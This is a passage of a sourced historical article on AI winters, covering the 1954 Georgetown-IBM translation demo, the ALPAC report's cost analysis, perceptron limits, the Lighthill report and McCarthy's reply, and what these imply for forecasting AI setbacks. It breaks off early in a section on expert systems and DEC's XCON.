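# AI winters and other sudden setbacks in technology, and what they imply for forecasts of AI

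## What an AI winter is, and four kinds of setback

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to get machines to do what takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. It became a named field around a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI research, and interest in it, fall sharply after results disappoint high expectations. The phrase dates from 1984 and plays on "nuclear winter". Popular accounts usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, though historians dispute the first.

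"Setback" is a more general term for any marked interruption in a technology's progress, funding or use. A minority of setbacks are crises, which threaten the survival of a field, an industry or a system in its present form.

### Rules and networks

Researchers have built AI in two main ways. In symbolic AI, people write rules, and the program applies them to symbols that stand for facts. A medical program might have a rule that if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, meningitis is possible. If the program gets a case wrong, somebody has to find the faulty rule and rewrite it. An expert system is a symbolic program that imitates a specialist's decisions with hundreds or thousands of such if-then rules.

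A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. It can learn to read handwritten digits without a programmer describing what each digit looks like. The network processes thousands of labelled images, and after each wrong answer a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths so that its answer for the same image would be slightly closer to right. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers of units between input and output. It has been the dominant method in AI since about 2012, and it needs a great deal of compute, the calculation used to train or run an AI system.

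For a long time the two approaches had little to do with each other. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that the major AI textbooks of the late 1970s and early 1980s dealt only with symbolic methods. So "AI" in 1985 and "AI" in 2015 were largely different techniques that different people worked on, which is a reason to be a bit wary of fitting a single curve to both periods.

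### Four things that can go wrong

A technical stall is a period in which a technology's performance stops improving, or improves much more slowly, because of difficulties with the problem or the method. For example, when AI researchers began studying computational complexity, they found that many of their key problems belonged to a class for which every known exact method can become impractically slow as the problem grows.

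A loss of funding happens when funders decide to pay less, whether or not there has been a stall. In 1973 the US Congress, worried about the military's power over university research, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without a direct military use. Haigh describes this law in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. The law concerned the Pentagon's relationship with universities, but AI labs were among the places that had depended on ARPA's money.

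A market crash is a large, rapid fall in the price of the shares or debt that finance a technology. It may happen because interest rates have risen or because buyers paid too much. Existing programs still work as well as they did before the crash, but the companies behind them may soon be unable to borrow.

A technology can also stop advancing or being used after an accident or a political decision. Even if it works well and has plenty of funding, a regulator may ground the fleet, a government may ban new construction, or the public may avoid it.

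These setbacks often arrive together, and one can cause another, which is probably why people talk about them as a single event. But they can come apart. Take an invented field that works on turning speech into text. It has a budget of $100 million a year and spends half on salaries and half on compute, and its best program gets 20 words in every 100 wrong. Then the government halves the budget. Labs close and students pick other subjects. Over the next four years, though, the price of a given amount of calculation falls by three quarters, so the $25 million that the field still spends on compute buys twice as much calculation as the old $50 million did. The surviving labs get the error rate down to 12 words in 100. Anyone who looks at the grants sees a deep winter, and anyone who looks at the error rate sees no stall at all. (The reverse can happen too: a budget that doubles while the error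 rate stays stuck at 20 is a stall that a chart of funding would hide.)

Real speech recognition had a similar history. In 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s home computers could produce usable transcripts of continuous speech. Between those dates, Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and did not bottom out until around 1999. IBM did not regard its speech group's work as AI, so speech recognition could improve during the AI slump without anybody finding it odd.

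### Ways of measuring a winter

The AI Index (2018), a yearly statistical survey of the field, sorts its main data into "volume of activity" (students, investment, conference attendance) and "technical performance" (for example, how well programs answer questions or how fast computers can learn to detect objects). The distinction is useful because a loss of funding should show up in the activity figures and a technical stall in the performance figures. However, each measure has weaknesses.

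Grants are the most direct measure of funding, but early AI funding was very concentrated. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. A total for the whole field therefore mostly reflects a couple of labs, which also supplied many of the people who later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs.

Membership figures cover a wider population. The ACM's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when the elite labs are supposed to have been losing funding. Both could have happened, because joining a society costs far less than running a lab. Membership is therefore better evidence about interest than about money. It also lags, since a student who enters the field in a boom may still be paying dues well into the bust.

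Conference attendance clearly shows the boom and bust of the 1980s, and Menzies (2003) used it for that purpose in *21st-Century AI*. It is less reliable when the conferences themselves change. Two general meetings dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the time attendance had fully recovered, in the early 2010s, about a dozen specialised ones had taken over. A count of attendance at only the original two would have missed much of the recovery. *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes people who join online, which makes recent figures harder to compare with those from before the move online.

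Publications and printed mentions are easy to count, but the counts can mislead. In Google's database of scanned books, references to artificial intelligence in 2010 were less than a third as frequent as at their 1980s peak. Part of that fall is a real loss of interest, and part is relabelling. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who avoided the term "AI" after the collapse and wrote "informatics" or "analytics" instead. Trends also differed by place. In South Korea, AI publications and funding both rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while mentions of AI in English-language books were falling.

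Share prices are available for every trading day and tend to change before anything else does. But they reflect what buyers expect companies to earn, and they exist only for publicly traded companies, so they don't show when a university lab loses its contract.

The last measure, performance per year, is the most direct of these measures of the technology itself. Researchers give successive systems the same test and record how the error rate changes. Whether progress has slowed can still depend on how they express the change. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 10%, then to 5%, then to 2.5%, over three years. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5 to 2.5, which looks like a sharp slowdown, but the error rate has halved every year, which is a steady pace. Which description is right depends on what people want the system for.

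### The winters in published histories

Historians who use different measures will put the winters in different years. In *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) combined sixteen graphs of the history of AI from papers, blogs and presentations. They graded each graph on a "temperature" scale from +10 (a hot summer) to −10 (a cold winter), setting its highest point at +10 and its lowest at −10. They report that the graphs depict 1995 to 2010 as a winter.

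They were objecting to that picture. The Semantic Web, a plan published in 2001, was to label the data on web pages so that programs could interpret it and act as agents for their users. Work on it flourished in those same years, yet it appears in none of the sixteen graphs. Google Scholar returned 463 results for "software agents" from 1990 to 1994, 6,320 from 1995 to 1999 and 15,700 from 2000 to 2004. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen caution that such counts include duplicates and texts that use the words only in passing. They also note that the ACM's standard classification of computing puts the Semantic Web under information systems, so a count of papers in the AI category would leave it out.

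The agreement about 1995 to 2010 is weaker than it looks. The scale gives every graph a −10 somewhere, whether its author meant a catastrophe or a mild dip. One of the sixteen graphs comes from Menzies's 2003 article, so it cannot be evidence about the rest of the decade. Menzies in fact thought that AI in the new century had many reasons to be proud. The sixteen graphs are also not all independent. Toosi and colleagues adapted theirs from one by Noguchi and colleagues, and both papers are on the list. Toosi and colleagues also write that the second winter ended in the mid-1990s, about when the pooled cold period begins.

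The table puts the written accounts side by side, which makes the disagreement easier to see. It adds *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), a history of the promises that American AI researchers made to their funders.

| History | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Toosi and colleagues | From funding cuts in the late 1960s until the 1980s | Until the mid-1990s |
| Garvey | From the early 1970s | From the late 1980s |
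| Haigh, in Communications of the ACM | None | Late 1980s until about 2010 |
| Pitkäranta and Hyvönen | 1970s | Includes 1995 to 2010, on the sixteen graphs |

Some of this is just imprecision. Toosi and colleagues place the final collapse of the expert-system industry at the end of the 1990s, some years after the end of the winter it supposedly caused. Some of it also comes from the choice of measure. Toosi and colleagues graph public excitement, while Haigh relies on printed mentions, attendance and membership, and Garvey tracks promises and funding.

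### Two arguments about the future

Two terms help explain why the dates matter for forecasting. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often an event happens.

If the reference class is AI since 1956 and the event is the start of a winter, Toosi and colleagues' dates give two winters in roughly fifty non-winter years, a hazard rate of about 4% a year. Haigh counts one winter in about the same number of years, which gives 2%. The difference comes from a dispute among historians about the 1970s. Neither figure is very reliable, because each is based on only one or two events and assumes that the hazard rate has stayed the same for seventy years. A forecaster could also reasonably decide that an industry with billions of dollars of private investment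 has little in common with a few university labs on military contracts, and compare it with other investment booms instead.

One common argument is that AI has stalled and lost its backing before, so it may do so again. Garvey writes that "the booms have always been followed by busts", but that "always" covers two booms, since the third was still under way at the time. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, who describe earlier bouts of inflated hope about software agents, concede that these prove nothing about what comes next. The argument is stronger when it names a cause that could operate again. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on one possible cause. Moravec recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much, delivered less, and then promised even more in the next proposal because they felt unable to promise less. Determining whether something similar is happening today requires evidence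 about current funders and researchers, which a count of past winters doesn't provide.

The other argument is that a clean record, meaning a history with no serious crisis so far, does not show that a system is safe. AI has had winters, but no accident has yet halted the whole field, so its record is clean for that kind of setback. A system with a 5% chance of disaster every year still has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). Ten quiet years are therefore likely whether a system is safe or carries this much risk. They are, however, good evidence against a much larger risk. If the chance of disaster were 50% a year, a system would get through ten years without one only about once in a thousand tries.

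## Machine translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report, 1954 to 1980

Machine translation was the first branch of AI to lose most of its public funding. The cuts came in the United States after a government committee found in 1966 that machine translation was worse than human translation and no cheaper. Hopes for the technology had been high since a demonstration in New York in 1954.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

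On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations almost at once, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next morning. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system. It had only 250 dictionary entries (word stems and endings) and six rules, and it translated a little over 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry.

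Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the program worked. Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents, plus code numbers that determined which rule the program applied. To translate the Russian phrase *velichina ugla* ("magnitude of angle"), the program first copied out "magnitude", the only equivalent listed for *velichina*. It then split *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem could mean "coal" or "angle", because two Russian nouns share it. A code on the stem made the program check the next entry, and the code on *-a* selected "angle". (The ending *-ya* would have selected "coal".) The ending *-a* also had an English equivalent, "of", which another rule moved in front of the noun.

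The other rules were about this simple. The program checked a neighbouring entry, chose between at most two English equivalents and sometimes swapped the order. It did not classify words as nouns or verbs. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so a translation program has to work out where English needs "the" or "a". The Georgetown team mostly avoided this problem by choosing sentences that could do without articles in English. The team wrote dictionary entries and codes specially for the sentences on other topics, which were the ones reporters liked best.

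The program did produce the translations, but the trouble came from extrapolating from them. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told reporters that machine translation in important fields might well be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules, and a New York newspaper reported that a hundred rules would govern 20,000 words. On those figures, the vocabulary would grow 80-fold and the rules only about 17-fold. That might be reasonable if new words needed no more rules than the old ones, but a wider range of texts also brings new meanings for words already in the dictionary, and the program needs some way to choose between them.

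Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and eventually it did. A grant came in June 1956, after Soviet researchers had taken up machine translation. The money was officially from the National Science Foundation (NSF) but actually from the CIA. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it, so the decade of research that the demonstration helped to fund had almost nothing to do with the method behind its famous sentences.

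### Simon's predictions

Expectations were just as high elsewhere in AI. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. Simon announced it in early 1956 by saying, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine" (quoted in Haigh's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*). In 1958 the two predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

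Simon went further in 1960, predicting that in much less than 25 years people would be technically able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to match the brain within a decade at solving problems and handling information. As machines replaced professionals, he thought, more of the workforce would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and less of it scientists and executives.

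The prediction about the brain was due to come true in 1970 and the one about organizations by 1985, and both failed. But Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that people also made over-optimistic forecasts about computer graphics and databases in those years, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed them. Such forecasts were common in most of computing. AI differed because its methods were further from doing what their inventors had promised, and because it had fewer paying users in the meantime.

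### What the ALPAC committee measured

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA had been paying for machine translation for about ten years, and they wanted outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee reasoned that an agency could support such research either because the science was worthwhile or because it would soon save money or meet a need, and decided that most of the work was supported for the second reason. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) therefore covers all aspects of translating Russian for the US government and uses human translators as the standard for judging machines.

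To judge translation quality, the committee relied partly on a test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers answered questions about Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's translation system, and the same output after a human editor had corrected it. Readers did worse with both machine versions than with the human translation, by the margins shown in the table.

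| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% less accurate | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% less accurate | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% less accurate | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% less accurate | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These are real losses, but a reader could usually work out what the raw output meant. The committee printed samples of four systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One system printed several possible meanings instead of choosing one, so it described orbital flights as "safe/not dangerous/secure". The Air Force's system translated the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", and a Georgetown system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", which is roughly its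 literal meaning.

The committee set some of the 1954 sentences next to the samples and noted that the older ones were more readable. The comparison was unfair because, as Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC*, the 1954 system had to handle only its own small set of sentences, while the four later systems were translating ordinary text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of them were still experimental.

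Machine translation was no faster, either. The Air Force took 109 days on average to produce a document using a machine and a human editor, or 44 days if it was urgent. Outside human translators took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand words, or about 75 days for an average document of 8,000 words. Most of the Air Force's delay came from editing, assembling the finished text with its figures and equations, and waiting between steps, not from the computer.

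Translating a thousand Russian words cost the Air Force $40 with its own translators, $36 with the machine and an editor, and $33 with outside contractors. The government's Joint Publications Research Service, which used specialists working part-time from home, charged the equivalent of $21.60. ALPAC judged the Service's translations better than the Air Force's machine-aided ones, and asked in its report why the Air Force was paying more for inferior work.

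Raw output without an editor was much cheaper, at $7.63. But its readers lose time, and their time costs money too. The committee put this into a formula:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here S is the saving per thousand words from using the machine, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader, N is the number of readers, and T_H and T_M are the hours a reader needs for the human and machine versions. The committee took W as $10, T_H as 0.08 hours and T_M as 0.16 hours. With those values the saving is $13.97 minus $0.80 per reader, so machine translation is cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of a translation.

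The value of T_M matters a lot here. It came from an experiment by a committee member, the psychologist John Carroll, in which readers took twice as long over raw output. The test in the table found them only 21% slower. If that figure is right, the machine stays cheaper up to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, depending on what exactly "21% slower" means. So the committee's conclusion holds for a document that a couple of hundred people will read and looks doubtful for one with thirty readers. (The formula also leaves out the drop in comprehension, which counts against the machine at any number of readers.)

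The committee also made an argument about demand that would have applied even to a good translation program. It found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Government translation of every kind cost about $13 million a year, so even a perfect machine that cost nothing to run could not have saved more than that. The agencies had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins went through the list of grants and thinks American research on machine translation itself received closer to $12–13 million, because the total also included computer equipment, work abroad, some unrelated linguistics and the committee's own expenses.

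ALPAC looked only at the US government's need for English versions of Russian documents. Hutchins faults it for ignoring what commerce and industry might want from translation. The same technology could have looked like a better investment if ALPAC had considered other users, although the output would have been just as poor.

### What happened after ALPAC

The committee made nine recommendations, none of them for work on fully automatic translation. It wanted support for ways of measuring translation quality, studies of why translations took so long, and practical aids such as computer-made glossaries. It had seen such glossaries in use in Mannheim, where the West German armed forces' translators underlined technical terms they were unsure of and a computer printed a list of equivalents. In a small trial, translators without such a list took 66% longer on average.

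The committee did not object to further research "in the name of science". Pierce separately proposed $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language using computers, because members of the Academy feared that people would read the report as a reason to cut that field too.

Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Writing in *Science* soon after the report came out, Nelson (1967) could list only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. But some of the decline came before the report. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's received no funding after 1963. Other projects outlasted the report. Wayne State University's continued until 1972 and the one at Texas until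 1975. ALPAC seems to have completed a withdrawal of funding that had already begun, and then to have kept new funding out.

People also kept using the old systems. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, reported that the programs at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base were still producing thousands of usable translations a year. Scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, had preferred machine translation to human translation when given the choice. Troike nevertheless thought the funding cut was well timed, because the existing programs had nearly reached the limits of their methods. If so, technical progress had stalled before the funding was cut.

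### The perceptron and "exclusive or"

Neural networks ran into trouble at about the same time, for different reasons. The best-known early one was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in a university laboratory in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, or connection strength, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. Training adjusts the weights a little after each wrong answer. If any set of weights gets every example right, Rosenblatt's training procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

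The catch is that for some quite simple tasks there is no such set. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, their weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t. The perceptron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To get all four cases right it needs:

1. Inputs 0 and 0, output 0: 0 ≤ t
2. Inputs 1 and 0, output 1: w₁ > t
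3. Inputs 0 and 1, output 1: w₂ > t
4. Inputs 1 and 1, output 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The first means that t is zero or positive, so 2t is at least as large as t, and w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights and threshold can satisfy all four, regardless of training.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5), and another outputs 1 only if both are (the same weights and a threshold of 1.5). A final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5. This gives the correct outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases. But a person chose these weights, and in the 1960s researchers had no generally known, practical way for a network to learn the weights of its middle units from examples.

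### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Its theorems were much stronger than the result about "exclusive or" for which it is often remembered. Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons that take a picture made of black and white points as input. A layer of fixed detectors sits between the picture and the output unit, which computes a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. A detector can compute anything from the points it is connected to, and Minsky and Papert asked how many points it has to be connected to.

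For some tasks, small detectors are not enough. A perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one of its detectors is connected to every point in the picture. ("Exclusive or" is this task with two points.) In a picture of 10 by 10 points, that detector needs 100 inputs, which defeats the purpose of combining many small pieces of local evidence. Minsky and Papert also showed that to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs a detector that covers ever more points as the picture gets larger.

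Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several layers of trainable weights have the same limits. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the theory to such networks would be sterile, and they described confirming or rejecting this judgement as an important research problem. Multilayer networks later revived the field, so the judgement was wrong, though the theorems still hold.

In a 1996 study of the controversy over the book and how much it contributed to the decline in neural network research, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the proofs left a good deal of room for interpretation. In his view, the official reading, that further progress with neural networks was impossible, took hold because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the field's legitimate approach, with its own authorities and system for allocating resources.

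The timing fits that account fairly well. ARPA had generously funded the symbolic laboratories at MIT and Stanford throughout the 1960s, well before the book appeared. Minsky had helped to found the MIT laboratory, so he was hardly a neutral judge of a competing approach. The book probably sped up a shift of people and money that was already under way, and gave funders a respectable reason for it. Some work on networks continued under other names, such as "pattern recognition".

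### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the critic was James Lighthill, who came from outside AI. He was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, asked him for a personal view of AI, and he wrote one after about two months of reading and correspondence. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several specialists' replies.

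Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that take over particular jobs from people, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or working out the structure of a chemical compound.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** computer models that psychologists and biologists can compare with data on brains and behaviour.
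- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots":** devices and programs that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job, for instance by playing chess or stacking toy blocks.

Lighthill thought that A and C had respectable achievements, though smaller ones than people had hoped for, and that B was failing. He saw automation (A) and brain science (C) as separate subjects joined only by B, so if B failed, there was no such field as AI. He expected AI research to break up over the next 25 years, with A moving closer to engineering and C to psychology and neurobiology.

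Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. He made it in words, but numbers make it clearer. Suppose a program is searching for a sequence of steps that solves a problem, with ten choices at each step. There are 100,000 possible paths after five steps and ten billion after ten. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, because each step multiplies the work by ten. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving this explosion rapidly cancelled out the benefit of more powerful computers. It also explained why programs that did well with a few blocks on a table failed in larger settings.

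A program can avoid this problem by skipping most of the paths. If it discards all but two of the ten choices at each step, ten steps leave only 1,024 paths. Lighthill accepted that such methods worked, and gave the example of chess programs, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that people had devised. The best programs were about as good as an experienced club player. But he thought their intelligence came from the people who had written the formula, and that the computer supplied only speed and reliability. He considered a program that could solve problems in general, without people putting in detailed knowledge of each subject, "as remote as ever".

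Lighthill was right that the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, but he could not show that people would always have to supply the knowledge that narrows the search. His evidence was that learning programs had so far done badly, which was true in 1972. He applied the same reasoning to particular tasks and judged that recognising handwriting "appears completely out of reach", but by the 1990s machines were reading handwritten amounts on cheques.

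### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had named AI and ran the Stanford laboratory, debated Lighthill in London in 1973 and replied in print the next year. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected first to the categories. He thought the main business of AI was to study how problem solving works, whether in an animal, a person or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill's scheme included this work only as a bridge, so he judged it by what it contributed to other fields. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made much the same point in his reply to the survey, and proposed that B stand for "basic research".

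McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. In the field, "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. Lighthill had also observed that programs needed a lot of built-in knowledge. McCarthy replied that finding good ways to represent knowledge in a computer was a central research problem, and that most researchers wanted more progress on it before they tried to get machines to acquire knowledge for themselves.

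McCarthy also disputed some of Lighthill's comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft as a success of ordinary control engineering. McCarthy pointed out that the system relied on radio signals and a runway that was guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

McCarthy's review was frank about the field's faults. He complained that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published this without explaining how the program worked or what they had learned from it. He wrote that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions with dates, based on schemes that turned out not to work, and he asked them to be more guarded. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful". He also mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs were not well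 beyond amateur level by 1978. The programs improved, but he lost the bet to the Scottish player David Levy, who beat the best program in a match that year.

The two men agreed more about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought that progress had been slower than predicted and that general methods had disappointed. They disagreed about whether the remaining problems were a reason to stop funding the research or were the work still to be done, and the technical evidence available in 1973 could not settle that.

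### Why the council wanted a report

Haigh believes the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, Britain's most important AI centre. Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the model that most US researchers used. The department also had bitter internal quarrels.

The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers and concluded in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council gave a preliminary steer to a report that it presented as independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions the council's worries about cost and calls the steer quite strong. Agar adds an explanation unrelated to Edinburgh. Throughout his career, Lighthill had held that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, a principle that tends to favour categories A and C, which serve outside users, over B.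 Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the same council in the 1960s, with two main areas and a bridge between them, and Lighthill apparently used it to argue against him.

None of this weakens the argument about search, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it does affect what a forecaster can learn from the episode. If a neutral observer had found AI stuck, that would be some evidence of a technical stall. Because the funder already had doubts and chose a reviewer likely to share them, the episode is better evidence about the funder than about the technology.

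Even so, the effects in Britain were severe. An introduction published with the papers describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among the academic establishment, including the council. Research continued at a lower level, and the next large British programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982.

### American defence money

Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill's criticisms led American funders to ask harder questions, a link often made in accounts of a first AI winter. Those funders had their own reasons to ask them. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, that required Defense Department research to have a direct relationship to a military function. Haigh dates the law aimed at ARPA in particular to 1973, but it continued this policy, which was older than Lighthill's report.

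The change hit AI hard because its leading laboratories had relied on ARPA, which in the 1960s funded well-connected groups without formal competition or a demand for particular results. Minsky's group at MIT belonged to a larger project that J. C. R. Licklider had funded from ARPA and later returned to MIT to run. After it was renamed DARPA (the D is for "Defense"), the agency wanted a more direct military justification and attached more conditions.

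A dispute over speech understanding shows the effect of the new conditions. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme with a written target: a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, but it accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow, fixed grammar, and it processed speech much more slowly than people talk. DARPA declined to pay for the follow-up programme that the researchers had proposed, although they could argue that they had met the target as written. According to the usual account in AI histories, the agency had hoped for a system that a pilot could give orders to, and felt cheated when it got one that understood English only if the speaker kept to a set form.

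(Many accounts also have DARPA cancelling a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974. That is hard to reconcile with a programme that ran its full five years, so the cancellation may really be the refusal to renew.)

### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh's case against a first winter begins with the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Membership roughly doubled from 1969 to 1973, growing about 19% a year, and then rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. So growth sped up in the years that people describe as the depth of the winter. General enthusiasm for computing doesn't explain this, since the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

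The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's scanned books from 1970 to 1980, after stalling for a few years in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979.

All of this is evidence about interest in AI, and it could reveal little about money. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading laboratories had employed 300 people in total and had to dismiss a third of them. That would have been a disaster for those laboratories, but even if all 100 had also let their SIGART membership lapse, total membership would still have risen by well over 2,000.

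Haigh concedes that any slowdown connected with DARPA would have hit hardest at the few famous laboratories whose members were most likely to write memoirs. His slides illustrate the field's concentration with seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. If those two universities had a bad decade, people would remember it as a bad decade for the whole field, regardless of what was happening at the dozens of other places taking up the subject.

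A period counts as a winter only if funding and interest both fall sharply. In the 1970s interest rose, at least in the United States and in English-language books, so Haigh is right that the field as a whole had no winter. Funding did fall sharply for American machine translation and for British AI. The big American laboratories clearly faced harder terms of support, but how far their funding fell is less certain. Settling that would take yearly figures for combined DARPA and NSF funding to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, adjusted for the decade's high inflation.

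## The rise and collapse of expert systems, 1980 to 1993

Historians disagree about whether AI had a winter in the 1970s, but they agree that it had one from the late 1980s. The boom before it was mostly in expert systems, rule-based programs that imitate specialists. AI had depended almost entirely on government funding in earlier decades, but in the 1980s companies also bought it because they expected it to save them money. Disappointing results could therefore drive away customers as well as funders.

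### How an expert system works

An expert system has a set of rules, a store of facts about the case at hand, and an inference engine, which is the program that compares the two. Suppose a computer maker wants to check its customers' orders. It might start with three rules about disk drives and disk controllers (the circuit boards that connect drives to the rest of the computer):

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
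2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive, a processor and one cabinet, which the processor fills. Only rule 1 fits these facts, so the engine adds a controller. The controller now has no place and there is no free slot, so rule 3 fits and the engine adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 now fits, so the engine puts the controller in the new cabinet. No rule fits any more, so the engine stops. No programmer specified the order 1, 3, 2. If somebody doubts the result, the program can list the rules it applied.

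The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, they interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, loaded them into an engine and ran test cases. When the answer was wrong, they followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, in this way. The group then removed the medical rules and kept the engine so that other people could add rules about other subjects. Companies later sold such empty engines as "shells". Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly capable professional.

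### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The usual evidence that this could pay was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. DEC let customers choose their own components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order had about 90 components. Technical editors had to work out whether the parts were compatible, what was missing and where everything went. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the job with conventional programs.

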